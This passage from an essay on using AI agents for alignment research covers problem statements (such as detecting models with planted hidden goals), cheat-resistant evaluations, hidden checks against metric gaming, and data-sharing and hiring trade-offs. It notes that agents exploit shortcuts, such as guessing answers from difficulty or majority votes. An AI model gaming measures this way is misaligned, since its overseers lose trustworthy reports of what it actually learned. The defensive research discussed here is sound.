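Researchers can start by stating the problem precisely. "Find out whether models have hidden goals" leaves an agent to guess what would count as an answer. A better statement might give the agent 20 models, half of them with planted goals, and ask it to identify that half without using the models' training data. It would also list what people have already tried and which shortcuts are forbidden. A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggests having an AI search the archives of the forum LessWrong for alignment ideas that could be tested with a metric. The reader also proposes that two experts who disagree design an experiment for which they predict different results, bet on it publicly, and agree in advance that the loser will concede.

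Writing good problem statements takes time from the few people who understand the problem, and a precise statement can still specify the wrong problem. The planted-goal task, for instance, would do this if planted goals don't resemble natural ones. The statement should also leave the method open, since Wen and colleagues' agents did worse when they started from a list of specific ideas.

Better measures can help more, but they need constant maintenance. Wen and colleagues think designing evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research, and they put a lot of work into making their own tests hard to cheat on. In the coding data, for example, they included equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so that agents couldn't use difficulty to guess whether a solution was correct. On the math problems, the agents noticed that the most common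 answer was often right, which they could use without learning anything about supervision.

Even without cheating, a measure can stop tracking what it was meant to measure as models change and agents keep optimizing it. A team can watch for this by regularly running a slower, more expensive check that the agents never see. If the score on the original measure rises from 60 to 90 while the score on the expensive check stays at 55, the team should stop using the original measure as a target. The check costs money and takes up reviewers' time for as long as the agents keep working, and it may miss the same problems as the original measure.

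Shared tools and data would save teams from repeating the same preparation, though somebody has to collect, clean and host the data. Bowkis and colleagues suggest collecting the notes, meeting records and code from finished research projects, then testing whether agents can continue a project as well as people did. These records would show how researchers made decisions that published papers leave out. Wen and colleagues add that agents' logs of failed experiments could help train future agents.

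Sharing also has risks. Records used to teach agents alignment research may also make them better at capabilities research. Published tests can end up in training data, and models may then learn to recognize them. If every team uses the same tools, a flaw in one tool affects all their results, so a few teams should keep building their own. Access controls would reduce the first two risks but also exclude some of the outside researchers who need the data most.

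Finally, organizations can move people to formalization, which may be the bottleneck for most alignment agendas. Africa recommends that funders stop paying mainly for people who implement experiments and instead support open-ended technical work and formalization, because choosing the right experiments becomes more valuable as experiments get cheaper. Africa also favors hiring many more people with good research judgment, but has low confidence in this recommendation.

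There is no good test for that kind of judgment, so funders may choose people by reputation. Researchers develop it partly by running experiments and seeing their ideas fail. If organizations stop hiring people to do that, they may save money now but have too few people with good judgment in five years. They would also have fewer people who can tell when an agent's experiment has gone wrong. Keeping some junior researchers on experiments that agents could do faster would help with both problems, though it would look inefficient. Africa's advice also relies on a March 2026 forecast that AI wouldn't transform formalization within 18 months. Africa suggests testing leading models on formalization and on rating research directions. Repeating those tests with each new model would show whether people are still needed for that work.
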